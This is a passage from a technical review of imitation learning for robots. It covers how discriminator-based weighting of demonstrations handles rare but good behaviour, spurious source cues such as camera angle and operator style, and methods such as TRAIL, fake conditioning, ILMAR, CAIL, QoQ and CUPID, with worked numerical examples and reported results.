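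For tasks with finitely many states and predictable transitions, Yue and colleagues also proved an error bound that doesn't grow with the length of the task, as the bound for cloning the expert does. It requires enough recorded actions that lead from unfamiliar starting states to familiar ones. The proof covers only returns that take a single step, and a robot that has knocked over a cup may need many steps to get back to a familiar state.

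These results come from recorded data, so applying them to live corrections is an inference, but there are three reasons to expect the problem to be worse with live corrections.

First, the trusted set often has no comparable examples, as with the toppled cup. Good and bad ways of lifting it may both get weights near zero, and the difference between those weights may be little more than noise.

Second, WGAIL's formula would lower a correction's weight for differing from the agent's habits, even though a correction is meant to change those habits. A corrected action with d = 0.8 and π = 0.02 gets a weight of 0.28. If the data also contain the agent's usual mistake, which the agent makes half the time (π = 0.5), that mistake gets the same weight with a d of only 0.14.

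Third, repeating the correction doesn't help. With exact density ratios, a pair's share of the weighted data equals its share of the trusted set, so if the adviser demonstrates the same recovery twice as often, each copy gets about half the weight. The developer could add the corrections to the trusted set, but would then be assuming they are good instead of using the discriminator to estimate their quality.

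### Several good ways of doing a task

A *mode* is one of several distinct ways of doing a task well. Suppose half the demonstrators steer 20° left around an obstacle and half steer 20° right. Both modes are common, so neither gets a low weight for being rare, but the policy may still fail to reproduce them. If it can output only one steering angle plus a fixed amount of noise, behaviour cloning trains it to output the average, 0°, and it drives into the obstacle.

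Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, trace such failures to how training measures the difference between the expert's behaviour p_E and the agent's behaviour p_π. Behaviour cloning minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p_E log(p_E/p_π).

This becomes infinite if the agent never does something that the expert does. It is therefore *mode-covering*: the policy has to include every mode, even at the cost of bad actions in between. Reversing the roles gives

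reverse KL = Σ p_π log(p_π/p_E),

which becomes infinite if the agent does something that the expert never does. It is *mode-seeking*: the policy can ignore a mode without an infinite penalty, but can't add actions of its own. GAIL's measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, always stays finite.

Ke and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among three actions, two of which the expert takes equally often. Call these "left" and "right", and let the third be "straight on". If the agent can't reproduce the expert's even split, it may have to choose between two imperfect policies:

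| Policy | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 30% left, 30% right, 40% straight on | 0.51 | 0.16 | infinite |

A lower divergence is better, so KL and Jensen–Shannon both favour the policy that crashes 40% of the time, while reverse KL favours the safe one. Jensen–Shannon would also favour the safe policy if the other one crashed more than half the time. In a small grid world with an undesirable central square, Ke and colleagues found that the best policy under reverse KL went round one side, while the best policies under KL and Jensen–Shannon went through the middle.

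Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe GAIL as averaging over strategies, while Wang, Merel and colleagues call it mode-seeking. According to Ke and colleagues, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can produce either result, depending on the task, the demonstrations and the starting point of training, which helps to reconcile the two descriptions.

Their evidence for reverse KL on data with several modes comes from small problems like these. Their harder simulated tasks used demonstrations with a single mode, and to train reliably they had to add some of the task's true reward to the learning signal. Reverse KL also doesn't select modes by quality. The mode the agent adopts depends on the mix of demonstrations and the starting point, and Wang and colleagues warn in the WGAIL paper that it may not be a good one.

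### Giving each mode its own code

InfoGAIL (Li, Song and Ermon) is designed to keep the modes separate. The agent draws a code c, such as 1 or 2, before each attempt, and its policy π(a|s,c) depends on that code until the attempt ends. An additional network, Q(c|s,a), is trained to predict the code from the agent's state-action pairs, and the agent gets an extra reward when the prediction is right. The agent therefore learns behaviour that is recognisably different under each code, while GAIL's usual reward keeps that behaviour close to the demonstrations.

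Li and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with 80 demonstrations of overtaking, some on the left and some on the right. Without labels, InfoGAIL assigned 81.9% of the expert's pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method, and 90.8% for a network trained with labels. Plain GAIL mixed the two manoeuvres, so the car passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to a discriminator that scores one pair at a time. Each pair can resemble part of a demonstration even if the whole manoeuvre resembles none of them.

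InfoGAIL's discriminator still receives only the state and the action, so a rare mode can still score poorly. Suppose 95% of demonstrators pass on the left and 5% on the right, but the agent passes on each side half the time because it draws its two codes equally often and uses one for each side. If the sides differ only in frequency, an ideal discriminator outputs d = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5) = 0.09 for passing on the right, which gives a reward of 0.10, and d = 0.66 for passing on the left, which gives a reward of 1.06. Training therefore pushes the agent away from passing on the right, even if both manoeuvres are equally good.

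Imbalances like this are common. *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) gives the example of motion recordings of dogs, which spend far more time walking than jumping. Its method estimates how common each mode is in the recordings and draws the codes in those proportions. If the codes in the overtaking example were drawn 95% and 5% of the time, d would be 0.5 for both sides. *Ess-InfoGAIL* also learns the proportions, using a few labelled demonstrations.

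Another solution is a *conditional discriminator*, which receives information about the mode. Wang, Merel and colleagues train an encoder that summarises each demonstration as a list of numbers, z. Both the policy and the discriminator receive z, so the reward −log(1 − d(s,a|z)) compares the agent with a particular demonstration instead of the whole dataset. If z identifies the mode, the discriminator handles only one mode at a time, so covering or seeking modes is no longer an issue. With demonstrations from the 60 walking policies, this method reproduced a wide range of movements, while GAIL blended behaviours and produced much less variety.

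Wang, Merel and colleagues didn't use their discriminator to weight demonstrations, but the same idea could stop pair C from being down-weighted. Suppose the alternative route makes up 1.25% of the trusted set and 25% of the mixed set, and pair C is 8% of the route's data in both. C's weight, the density ratio, is 0.05 across all the data but 8%/8% = 1 within the route. A clumsy step that is common on this route in the mixed set but rare in the trusted set would still get a weight below 1. However, a trusted set of 1,000 pairs would have only about 12 from this route, too few for reliable ratios, and if the trusted set doesn't include the route at all, there is nothing to compare with.

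Codes also don't always separate the modes. In *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared InfoGAIL and Wang, Merel and colleagues' method with their own cloning method, which tries many codes for each demonstration and keeps the one that best predicts the recorded actions. On a four-legged robot learning to move in six directions, the expert's average return was 1,032. The cloning method reached 1,073, InfoGAIL −15, and Wang, Merel and colleagues' method −573. On a simpler task with three circular paths, the two older methods reached 77% and 91% of the expert's return.

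Even perfect separation doesn't show which modes are good. If some operators always pause at the handle, their demonstrations may form a separate mode, and a discriminator that compares the agent only with that mode would reward pausing. Someone still has to judge the modes, though judging a few modes is less work than judging thousands of pairs. *Behavior Uncloning* (2026) uses such judgements. Each demonstration has a mode label, and the developer lists the acceptable modes, which can include rare ones. The method then edits an already trained policy towards the listed modes.

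### When to down-weight rare behaviour anyway

Down-weighting a good but rare mode can make a limited policy safer. If the policy can output only one steering angle, equal weights for left and right average out to steering into the obstacle. With a weight of 4 for left and 0.05 for right, the average is −19.5°, and the car passes safely on the left. Ke and colleagues argue more generally that following one demonstrated mode is often enough, and that failures are more predictable if the agent stays close to behaviour that people have shown.

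Rarity can also be evidence of risk. If experienced drivers almost never overtake through a certain gap, they may have a reason that the data don't show. Even if they have no such reason, a few examples may not be enough to learn a difficult manoeuvre.

Whether to give unusual behaviour a low weight depends on how much it would help if it is good and how much harm it would do if it is bad. Suppose an unusual grasp would save two seconds if it is good, but would break the cup if it is bad, which would take a minute to clean up. If the usual grasp works, trying the unusual one is worthwhile only if the chance that it is bad is below about 3% (2/62). A developer who can't be that sure the grasp is good should give it a low weight.

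During a recovery, such as when the cup is on its side, the usual grasp may be useless, and a policy that has learned nothing about this state will act arbitrarily. Yue and colleagues argue that in a state outside the expert data, an action that leads back to a familiar state is better than a random one. An imperfect recovery can therefore deserve a substantial weight.

A developer can identify many of these cases by training a second discriminator on states alone, to estimate how well the trusted set covers each state. If coverage is good, a low weight for an action in that state is evidence that experts prefer something else. If coverage is poor, the low weight is weak evidence about the action, and deleting the pair may remove the only recorded example of how to recover from that state.

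## When the classifier recognises the source of the data instead of its quality

Good behaviour can score poorly even when it is common. A discriminator's training labels record which dataset a pair came from, so any clue to the source lowers its loss, even if the clue is irrelevant to the task. Researchers call such irrelevant clues *spurious features*.

If a clue v, such as the camera angle, is independent of the behaviour b in both datasets, the density ratio is a product of two factors:

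p_E(b,v)/p_M(b,v) = [p_E(b)/p_M(b)] · [p_E(v)/p_M(v)].

The first factor compares behaviour, and the second depends only on the camera. If a new camera filmed all the trusted cup demonstrations and 100 of the 1,000 recordings in the mixed set, the second factor is 10 for those 100 recordings and 0 for the other 900, so the policy learns nothing from nine tenths of the mixed data, good or bad. The checks described earlier would not reveal this, because the discriminator is well calibrated at predicting the source and the weights still average 1. A positive-unlabelled loss doesn't help.

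### How success becomes a false negative

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) explains why spurious features gain influence in GAIL as the agent improves. At the start of training the agent always fails, so success reliably identifies an expert's episode. Later the agent succeeds too, but the discriminator still has to label its successes as agent behaviour. Success no longer separates the two classes, so the discriminator lowers its loss by finding quirks in the expert's recordings, which would be the only remaining difference if the agent were perfect.

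Suppose the expert always succeeds, and 90% of its recordings contain a quirk that appears in only 10% of the agent's episodes, regardless of success. When the agent succeeds 2% of the time, an ideal discriminator gives a successful agent episode without the quirk a score of 0.85, because success multiplies the density ratio by 50 and the missing quirk divides it by 9. Once the agent succeeds 90% of the time, success multiplies the ratio by only 1.1, and the score falls to 0.11. If neither dataset had the quirk, the score would be 0.53. Failures score 0 throughout, so the extra reward for succeeding without the quirk shrinks from 1.88 to 0.12.

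Żołna and colleagues tested their explanation in BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". Their discriminator reads a whole episode together with its instruction and gives one score at the end. To measure the harm from false negatives, they used the task's true reward to remove successful agent episodes from the discriminator's negative examples, a method they call *oracle filtering*. This is only a diagnostic, because a developer who had the true reward wouldn't need a discriminator.

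Their practical remedy, *fake conditioning*, replaces the instruction attached to each agent episode with a different one, chosen at random. An episode in which the agent correctly fetched a green ball might be paired with the instruction to fetch a red key. The episode almost certainly fails that instruction, so the negative label is now correct. But the discriminator can sometimes detect a fake instruction, for example when it names an object that isn't in the scene. A second discriminator, the *done detector*, therefore receives only correct instructions and learns to distinguish complete expert demonstrations from ones cut short. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' scores.

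The full datasets held between 125,000 and 354,000 demonstrations, just enough for behaviour cloning to succeed more than 99% of the time. With one sixty-fourth of the data, the success rates were as follows:

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
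| Fake conditioning and done detector | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Oracle filtering changed only which agent episodes counted as negative examples, so the difference between the second and third rows is good evidence that false negatives were hurting performance. With the full datasets, GAIL reached 94.9% to 98.7%. Perhaps the quirks of a small dataset are easier to memorise.

The problem also arises when there is only one instruction. For "go to the red ball", oracle filtering raised GAIL's success rate from 78.5% to 99.7%. Fake conditioning needs other instructions to swap in, so Żołna and colleagues trained the fake-conditioning agent on a wider range of objects. It reached 98.9% on the red ball. All the methods relied on the agent declaring when it had finished. In a test with one eighth of the data, removing this declaration cut fake conditioning's success rate on the hardest task from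 99.6% to 15.9%.

One variant takes its negative examples from the expert's own demonstrations, paired with the wrong instructions. Both classes then contain the same recordings, so the classifier can't use the camera or the operator to tell the classes apart. Combined with the done detector, this variant reached 93% or more on all three tasks with the smallest datasets. However, it only measures whether a recording fits its instruction, and a recording with a two-second pause at the handle fits "pick up the cup" as well as one without the pause.

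### TRAIL: making the discriminator forget irrelevant clues

While fake conditioning corrects the labels, *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRAIL, a method that stops the discriminator from using irrelevant clues. TRAIL requires two *constraining sets*, one from the expert's recordings and one from the agent's, chosen so that only spurious features distinguish them. The simplest choice is the first ten frames of every episode. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these frames show the lighting, the colour of the gripper and the positions of the objects, but almost no behaviour. Another option is to record random movements in both settings.

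For a batch of expert and agent frames, let

G = Σ log d(expert frame) + Σ log(1 − d(agent frame)),

which is the quantity that GAIL's discriminator maximises. TRAIL's discriminator maximises

G(ordinary frames) − G(constraining frames).

If the discriminator scores an expert's early frame 0.9 and an agent's 0.1, the second term contributes 0.21 for that pair. If it scores both 0.5, the term contributes 1.39. Training favours the larger value, so it pushes the discriminator to stop using whatever distinguishes the early frames. TRAIL drops the second term whenever accuracy on the constraining sets falls below one half, because the discriminator could otherwise keep increasing the term by labelling expert frames as the agent's and agent frames as the expert's.

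General-purpose regularisation can't replace this constraint. The discriminator must be able to locate blocks in the image to detect whether the robot is lifting the red one, and this ability also lets it memorise where the irrelevant blocks are.

TRAIL also uses *actor early stopping*, which ends an agent's episode once its score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still use success to distinguish the expert from the agent.

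The experiments used camera images of simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. The fairest comparison is with GAIL plus actor early stopping, which is TRAIL without the constraining sets. For lifting a red block, the best rewards in the first 12 hours of training were similar, about 155 for TRAIL and 165 for GAIL out of a possible 200. When two irrelevant blocks were also on the table, the best rewards were about 180 for TRAIL and 30 for GAIL.

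GAIL's discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. GAIL did much better when Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from those same positions, so that they no longer distinguished the agent from the expert. TRAIL also worked when the expert's gripper was a different colour from the agent's, while GAIL's performance fell. TRAIL still needed data augmentation (random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness). Without it, the reward with the extra blocks was only about 10.

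Żołna and colleagues also collected 25 new human demonstrations of the task with the extra blocks and left them out of training. The GAIL discriminator gave scores close to 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on, but scored the new ones below 0.5, classifying them as the agent's. TRAIL's discriminator scored both groups alike. Memorised clues can therefore make a discriminator give low scores to human demonstrations, even when they show the same task and were recorded in the same way as its training demonstrations.

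The constraint works only on clues that appear in the constraining sets. Early frames show appearance and layout, but not how fast or how smoothly someone moves. Adding later frames would eventually stop the classifier from using useful features, which may be why performance declined when the sets included more than about 20 frames per episode.

### Requiring a clue to work equally well everywhere

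Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, try to detect spurious features without constraining sets. They assume that a real sign of expert behaviour is equally informative in every setting, while the usefulness of a spurious one varies. Their penalty multiplies the discriminator's raw output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how the loss L_e in each setting e would respond to a change in w:

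L_e + λ(∂L_e/∂w)², evaluated at w = 1.

If the derivative isn't zero, the discriminator is either overconfident or underconfident in that setting.

For example, a feature might identify the source correctly 90% of the time in one laboratory and 60% of the time in another. With equal amounts of data from both, it is right 75% of the time overall, so a discriminator that relies on it outputs 0.75 or 0.25. These outputs are too close to 0.5 for the first laboratory and too far from it for the second. The derivatives are about −0.16 and +0.16, and both add to the penalty. A feature that is right 75% of the time in both laboratories incurs no penalty.

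The method therefore needs data from varied settings, such as demonstrations from several sources or agent behaviour from several stages of training. Ovinnikov and Buhmann write that nobody has to specify the settings explicitly. In the example, however, pooling the laboratories' data makes the two derivatives cancel, and the penalty disappears. The penalty also misses any clue that is equally reliable in every setting. If both laboratories had filmed all their trusted demonstrations with the new camera and everything else with the old one, the discriminator could keep using the camera angle.

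The penalty improved GAIL's average return on all four simulated robots, using a learner that kept agent data from earlier rounds. The average rose from 2,163 to 4,291 on Ant and from 3,129 to 3,705 on Walker2d, but the standard deviations were all above 1,000. A simple navigation task tested differences between demonstrators more directly, because each expert went through a different intermediate point. The penalty improved the average result there in only 16 of the 32 comparisons listed, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe the benefit as consistent. They left tests on images, where camera clues would appear, to future work.

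### Evidence from newer robots and policies

Humanoid robots often learn from recordings of human movement that software has converted to fit the robot's body. The conversion can make the feet slide along the floor or sink into it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *PDM* that discriminators use such artefacts to recognise the reference data. In one comparison, they replaced the converted movements with recordings of a simulated robot that had learned to perform them. The discriminator's raw scores for the reference and the agent moved closer together on 10 of 12 movements, but the agent followed the original movement more accurately on only six.

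The discriminator also soon told the learner from the reference robot when only the learner's actions included random variation. Giving both the same amount of noise brought their scores close together, but the learner moved most accurately when the reference robot had slightly less noise, so removing a clue to the source evidently doesn't guarantee a better policy.

A discriminator may also recognise the source of the data by speed. In *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026), an agent trained with GAIL learned a tabletop game from an expert whose commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the agent's were almost always at its own limit of 1.0. Sohm and colleagues suggest, without treating it as established, that the discriminator may have relied on this difference alone. A discriminator that fully exploited the difference would be almost perfect, but theirs was right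 only 55% to 60% of the time, perhaps partly because they froze it whenever it became too accurate.

*TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a retest on a current robot policy. Zhu and Wang trained OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, to imitate a more capable version of itself at putting objects on a plate in a simulator. A discriminator that received states and actions soon reached 99.8% accuracy, but the policy's success rate went from 26.2% before training to 25.4% after. Weaker training lowered the discriminator's accuracy to between 70% and 80% without helping the policy.

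Zhu and Wang then limited the discriminator's input to the positions of eight joints. The success rate stayed at 26.2% until they also raised the policy's learning rate. It then reached 68.8%, and 76.6% with further training. They didn't try the original inputs at the higher learning rate, so it is unknown how much the new inputs contributed.

Zhu and Wang's early results agree with a test in the TRAIL paper, in which Żołna and colleagues used an artificial discriminator that always identified the source correctly. Agents trained on its scores earned about half of TRAIL's reward for lifting a block and made no progress when there were irrelevant blocks on the table. Accuracy at recognising the source is therefore a poor guide to whether a discriminator's scores are useful. Zhu and Wang tested neither fake conditioning nor constraining sets, and it seems nobody has published a test of either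 remedy on a policy of this kind.

### Cameras, control devices and personal style

Even when both datasets come from people, the discriminator can tell them apart by equipment and habits. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared the first image of each episode in 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings from many sources. The datasets formed separate clusters with very little overlap. A discriminator given a trusted set from one laboratory and a mixed set from others could therefore recognise the laboratory before the robot had moved.

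Xing and colleagues found that a large policy network readily uses such clues, though they did not test discriminators. They trained π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on demonstrations of one object filmed from one angle and a second object filmed from another. When they asked for the second object while filming from the first angle, the robot went for the first object. The success rate on such unfamiliar combinations was 20%, and adding demonstrations of a third object filmed from both angles raised it to 75%. A developer could similarly protect a trusted set by recording some trusted demonstrations with every camera and control device that appears in the mixed set.

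Personal style is harder to balance. *CuraEval* (2026) notes that even successful demonstrations vary in speed, consistency and operator skill. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators trained on human data worked better without actions in their input, while those trained on synthetic data worked better with them on most tasks. They suspect the reason was speed. People had stopped whenever they considered the task done, but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the agent had to make similar movements at a different pace. Leaving out the actions removes some clues about the operator, but the discriminator then can't distinguish a good action from a bad one in the same state.

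Operators also differ in how they give corrections. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different levels of experience each supervised a robot arm that was learning to hang up mugs. One operator's intervention rate fell from 34.6% to 19.9% after three rounds, while the other two started at about 16% and ended at 11.8% and 14.7%. If the trusted corrections all came from someone who rarely intervenes, a classifier could treat a more cautious operator's early takeovers as unlike the trusted data, even if they were sensible.

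The control screen can also affect how consistent demonstrations look. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) argues that operators rely on whatever the screen shows them. If the policy can't observe the same cues, demonstrations that were consistent from the operator's point of view may look inconsistent in its observations. The same should apply to a discriminator that receives only those observations.

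Some of the features that identify a demonstrator are also relevant to quality. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) cites earlier work in which operator skill accounted for much of the variation in policy performance. LEOS-IL uses the differences between demonstrators to learn what good behaviour is. A discriminator that ignored everything characteristic of the tenth cup operator would also ignore the two-second pause. The developer therefore has to decide which differences the discriminator may not use. Camera angle is easy to rule out, but slow movement is a harder choice because it might be careful or hesitant.

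The developer can run two simple checks for this problem. One is to train a separate discriminator on first frames alone. If it predicts the source of new recordings better than chance, the datasets differ in something other than behaviour. The other is to leave one trusted operator out of training and score that person's demonstrations. If those demonstrations score no better than typical mixed data, the discriminator has probably learned to recognise the other trusted operators. This check requires at least two trusted operators. In the cup example, one person supplied the whole trusted set, so the developer can't tell from the data whether a high score reflects the decisive grasp or that person's other habits.

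## Scoring data by its consequences

If the developer could score each action by what it led to, a demonstrator's other habits wouldn't matter. A grasp that lifts the cup is useful no matter who performs it, and a rare route that works is as good as a common one. But a recording shows the outcome of the whole attempt, not of each action. An attempt can succeed despite a two-second pause or fail after a perfect approach, so a method that scores single actions has to estimate what each one contributed.

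ILID uses a simple rule of this kind, selecting actions that soon led to states the expert had visited. Yue and colleagues train a discriminator on states alone to recognise these states, then select up to K state-action pairs that preceded each one in the recording. Results improved as K grew, then levelled off. The policy learns from the extra pairs only in states outside the expert data, because in the expert's states they would conflict with the expert's own actions. Training became unstable without this restriction. The restriction also prevents the policy from using the extra pairs to learn a good alternative action in a state the expert visited. The rule selects nothing if none of the other recordings reach the expert's states.

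### ILMAR: comparing an action with the current policy

Fan and colleagues' proposal to compare each action with what the policy would do instead relies on the advantage function of reinforcement learning,

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s).

Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π, and V^π(s) is the expected total reward if it follows π from s onward. WGAIL measures advantage relative to the demonstrators' average, but here the baseline is the learner's own policy, which changes during training.

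Suppose success earns one point, and closing the gripper at the handle leads to success 90% of the time, a slower grasp 80% and waiting 60%. A policy that waits two thirds of the time and otherwise closes the gripper has a V of 0.7, so closing has an advantage of 0.2, the slower grasp 0.1 and waiting −0.1. The slower grasp is therefore worth learning at this stage, although an expert wouldn't use it. Once the policy always closes the gripper immediately, V rises to 0.9 and the slower grasp's advantage falls to −0.1.

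The demonstrations contain no rewards, so Fan and colleagues can't calculate advantages. Their method, ILMAR, trains a discriminator C(s,a₁,a₂) to estimate the probability that the first of two actions is better in state s. Training uses comparisons with assumed answers: the expert's action beats the policy's, and any demonstrated action, or the policy's own, beats a random one. When a₁ is the better action, the loss is

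−log C(s,a₁,a₂) − log(1 − C(s,a₂,a₁)).

(The paper prints this with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.) A demonstrated action gets the weight C(s,a,π(s)) if this exceeds one half, and zero otherwise. None of the assumed answers compares an ordinary demonstrator's action with the policy's, which is the most important comparison, so the network has to extrapolate from the others.

A meta-learning step supplies more evidence by testing what the weights do to the policy:

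1. Update the policy by weighted cloning.
2. Measure the new policy's loss on the expert demonstrations.
3. Adjust the discriminator so that its weights would have reduced this loss further.

The gradient of log π(a|s), written g(s,a), is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make action a more probable in state s. Slightly raising a pair's weight changes the expert loss in proportion to −g_E · g(s,a), where g_E is the average gradient over the expert's pairs. The step therefore raises the weight of pairs whose imitation makes the expert's actions more probable. If the expert always takes one route at a fork, learning the other route makes the expert's choice less probable, so the step lowers that route's weight even if it works equally well. In this respect, ILMAR still measures resemblance to the expert, though indirectly.

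Fan and colleagues used one trusted demonstration for each of four simulated robots. The mixed set contained 400 expert demonstrations and a varying number from four earlier checkpoints of the expert's training. Scores are averages on a scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert):

| Expert to weaker demonstrations | Unweighted cloning | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILMAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 98.4 | 65.6 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
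| 1 to 1 | 89.3 | 67.5 | 96.4 | 97.5 |
| 1 to 4 | 71.0 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 93.2 |

The last row overstates ILMAR's lead, because Fan and colleagues tuned the balance between ILMAR's two losses separately for each robot but ran the other methods with their published settings. In a test with five trusted demonstrations and the same balance for every robot, ILMAR scored 90.9 and ISW-BC 84.9. DWBC beat ILMAR on two of the four robots in the last row's setting.

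Comparing actions without the meta-learning step scored 87.8 in that setting, and the meta-learning step alone scored 58.6 and varied greatly between runs. Adding the step to ISW-BC improved its average return on all four robots, from 1,926 to 3,186 on Walker2d. ILMAR's weights also agreed fairly well with the true rewards, which it never used. Their rank correlation (1 means identical orderings) was 0.79 on Ant and 0.72 on a simulated humanoid.

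These results show that ILMAR makes good use of mediocre data. No dataset included a second, equally good way of doing the task, so the results don't show whether ILMAR would down-weight good but unusual behaviour.

### CAIL: adjusting scores to fit a ranking

CAIL, which appeared earlier as a competitor to PN-GAIL and COMPILER, tests its weights by checking whether the learned reward ranks demonstrations correctly. In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) give every demonstrated state-action pair an adjustable weight and ask people, or a program, to rank a few whole demonstrations. The *inner loss*, which trains the imitator, comes from AIRL, a relative of GAIL whose discriminator also yields a reward function. The *outer loss* checks the result. If the learned reward gives the worse of two ranked demonstrations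 a higher total than the better one, the outer loss is approximately the difference between the totals. For example, if the worse demonstration totals 15 and the better one 12, the outer loss is about 3.

CAIL begins each round with a trial update of the imitator, which it uses only to calculate how each weight affects the outer loss. It then changes the weights to reduce that loss and updates the imitator with the new weights. The outer loss evaluates the learned reward, not the robot's success. The framework accepts any loss that evaluates the imitator, so a different outer loss could measure performance more directly.

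In the experiments, people or programs had to rank only 5% of 200 demonstrations. On Reacher, a simulated arm that has to reach a point, CAIL's average return was −7.8, compared with −23.1 for 2IWIL, −25.9 for unweighted AIRL and −4.3 for the optimal policy. On Ant, CAIL had the highest average, but its lead over 2IWIL could be due to chance (p = 0.14). When Zhang and colleagues removed all the optimal demonstrations from the Ant data, CAIL still did best, and its lead was statistically significant. A real robot arm that had to carry a bottle past an obstacle succeeded in all 100 trials with CAIL and in 33 with AIRL.

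The comparison put 2IWIL at a disadvantage, because 2IWIL needs probabilities and Zhang and colleagues gave it evenly spaced scores derived from the ranking. CAIL scored −8.0 on Reacher when only two demonstrations were ranked. This is surprising, because a single comparison seems too little information to explain so large an improvement over AIRL, and they varied the number of ranked demonstrations only on this task.

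A ranking by outcome can place a rare route as high as a common one, which is an advantage over a density ratio. But the ranked demonstrations have to include the rare route or one like it, and a small random sample can easily miss it. The experiments didn't include this case either, and in the bottle task, detours counted as poor behaviour.

### QoQ: influence on a validation set

An *influence function* estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without training the model again. For an example z with loss ℓ(z) and any measured quantity f, it is

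influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) measures how the loss on z changes with the model's parameters. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, measures that loss's curvature, and z shifts the parameters less in directions where the curvature is high. Giving z slightly more weight shifts the parameters in proportion to −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), and multiplying this by ∇f gives the effect on f. If f is the loss on a validation set of good demonstrations, a negative influence means the example helps.

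Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, apply this idea to robot data in a method called QoQ. Inverting H is impractical for a large network, so they leave it out and rescale every gradient g(s,a) of log π(a|s) to length 1. The score of a training pair is then

max g(s′,a′) · g(s,a),

where the maximum runs over all pairs (s′,a′) in the validation set. Lee and colleagues average these scores over each demonstration and keep the demonstrations with the highest averages. Apart from the rescaling, the product is the one that drives ILMAR's meta-learning step, but QoQ takes the best match instead of the average match.

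Taking the maximum instead of the average should help rare behaviour. Suppose 19 of 20 validation pairs show a common route and one shows a rare route. If a training pair has a product of 0.9 with each validation pair from its own route and 0 with the others, averaging gives 0.86 for a common-route pair and 0.05 for a rare-route pair, while the maximum is 0.9 for both. Lee and colleagues chose the maximum for a related reason, that a validation pair showing how to place an object gives little information about how to turn a screw. In their banana-grasping experiment, the maximum selected better data than the average did and led to a higher success rate.

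Selecting whole demonstrations also worked better than selecting individual pairs. Selecting pairs kept many near-copies of the moment of grasping but left out reaching motions and alternative successful strategies. However, selecting whole demonstrations discards the good segments of a poor demonstration.

Lee and colleagues tested QoQ on a simulated arm that puts a drink can in a bin and on a real arm that grasps a banana. Each validation set had ten successful demonstrations. The alternatives, Behavior Retrieval and Flow Retrieval, select data that is similar to the validation set. Behavior Retrieval compares states and actions, while Flow Retrieval compares visual motion.

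| | Simulated can | Real banana |
|---|---|---|
| Successful and failed demonstrations | 100 and 100 | 60 and 40 |
| Share of selected pairs from successes, QoQ | 99.4% | 83.6% |
| Same share, best alternative | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Policy's success rate, QoQ | 99.2% | 86.7% |
| Policy's success rate, best alternative | 76.0% | 56.7% |

The poor demonstrations in this table were outright failures. A developer who has recorded the outcomes could delete them, and Lee and colleagues used the true number of successes to decide how many demonstrations to keep. A more informative test had no failures in its training data. The data showed an arm moving four objects, and the aim was to find the half of the data most useful for moving a fifth object, a banana. The resulting policy succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy trained on data chosen by Behavior Retrieval.

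QoQ measures how data affects the policy's ability to predict actions in a trusted validation set. A successful route that none of the ten validation demonstrations took can still score poorly because it has no close match among them.

### CUPID: influence on success

A lower prediction loss doesn't guarantee a more successful robot, because small errors can compound. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each demonstration's influence on the robot's results. It runs the trained policy, records each attempt as a success (+1) or a failure (−1), and calculates how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's actions. It then multiplies these contributions by the outcomes and averages over the attempts, so a demonstration gains credit for actions in successful attempts and loses credit for actions in failed ones. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts the same principle to the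 general-purpose robot policy π0.

One experiment tests whether a less common strategy survives data selection. A real robot arm had to tuck a bin under a receptacle. The operator slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and moved it in the rest. Agia and colleagues then made a hidden change to the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After data selection with CUPID, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

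DemInf, which gives predictable demonstrations higher scores, rated the less common strategy as lower quality because it varied more, and the resulting policy kept sliding. A version of CUPID that gave half its weight to a similar measure of consistency also produced a policy that kept sliding. That version had produced the best policies on data from a mix of skilled and unskilled operators, so a measure that helps filter out careless demonstrations can also down-weight useful variety.

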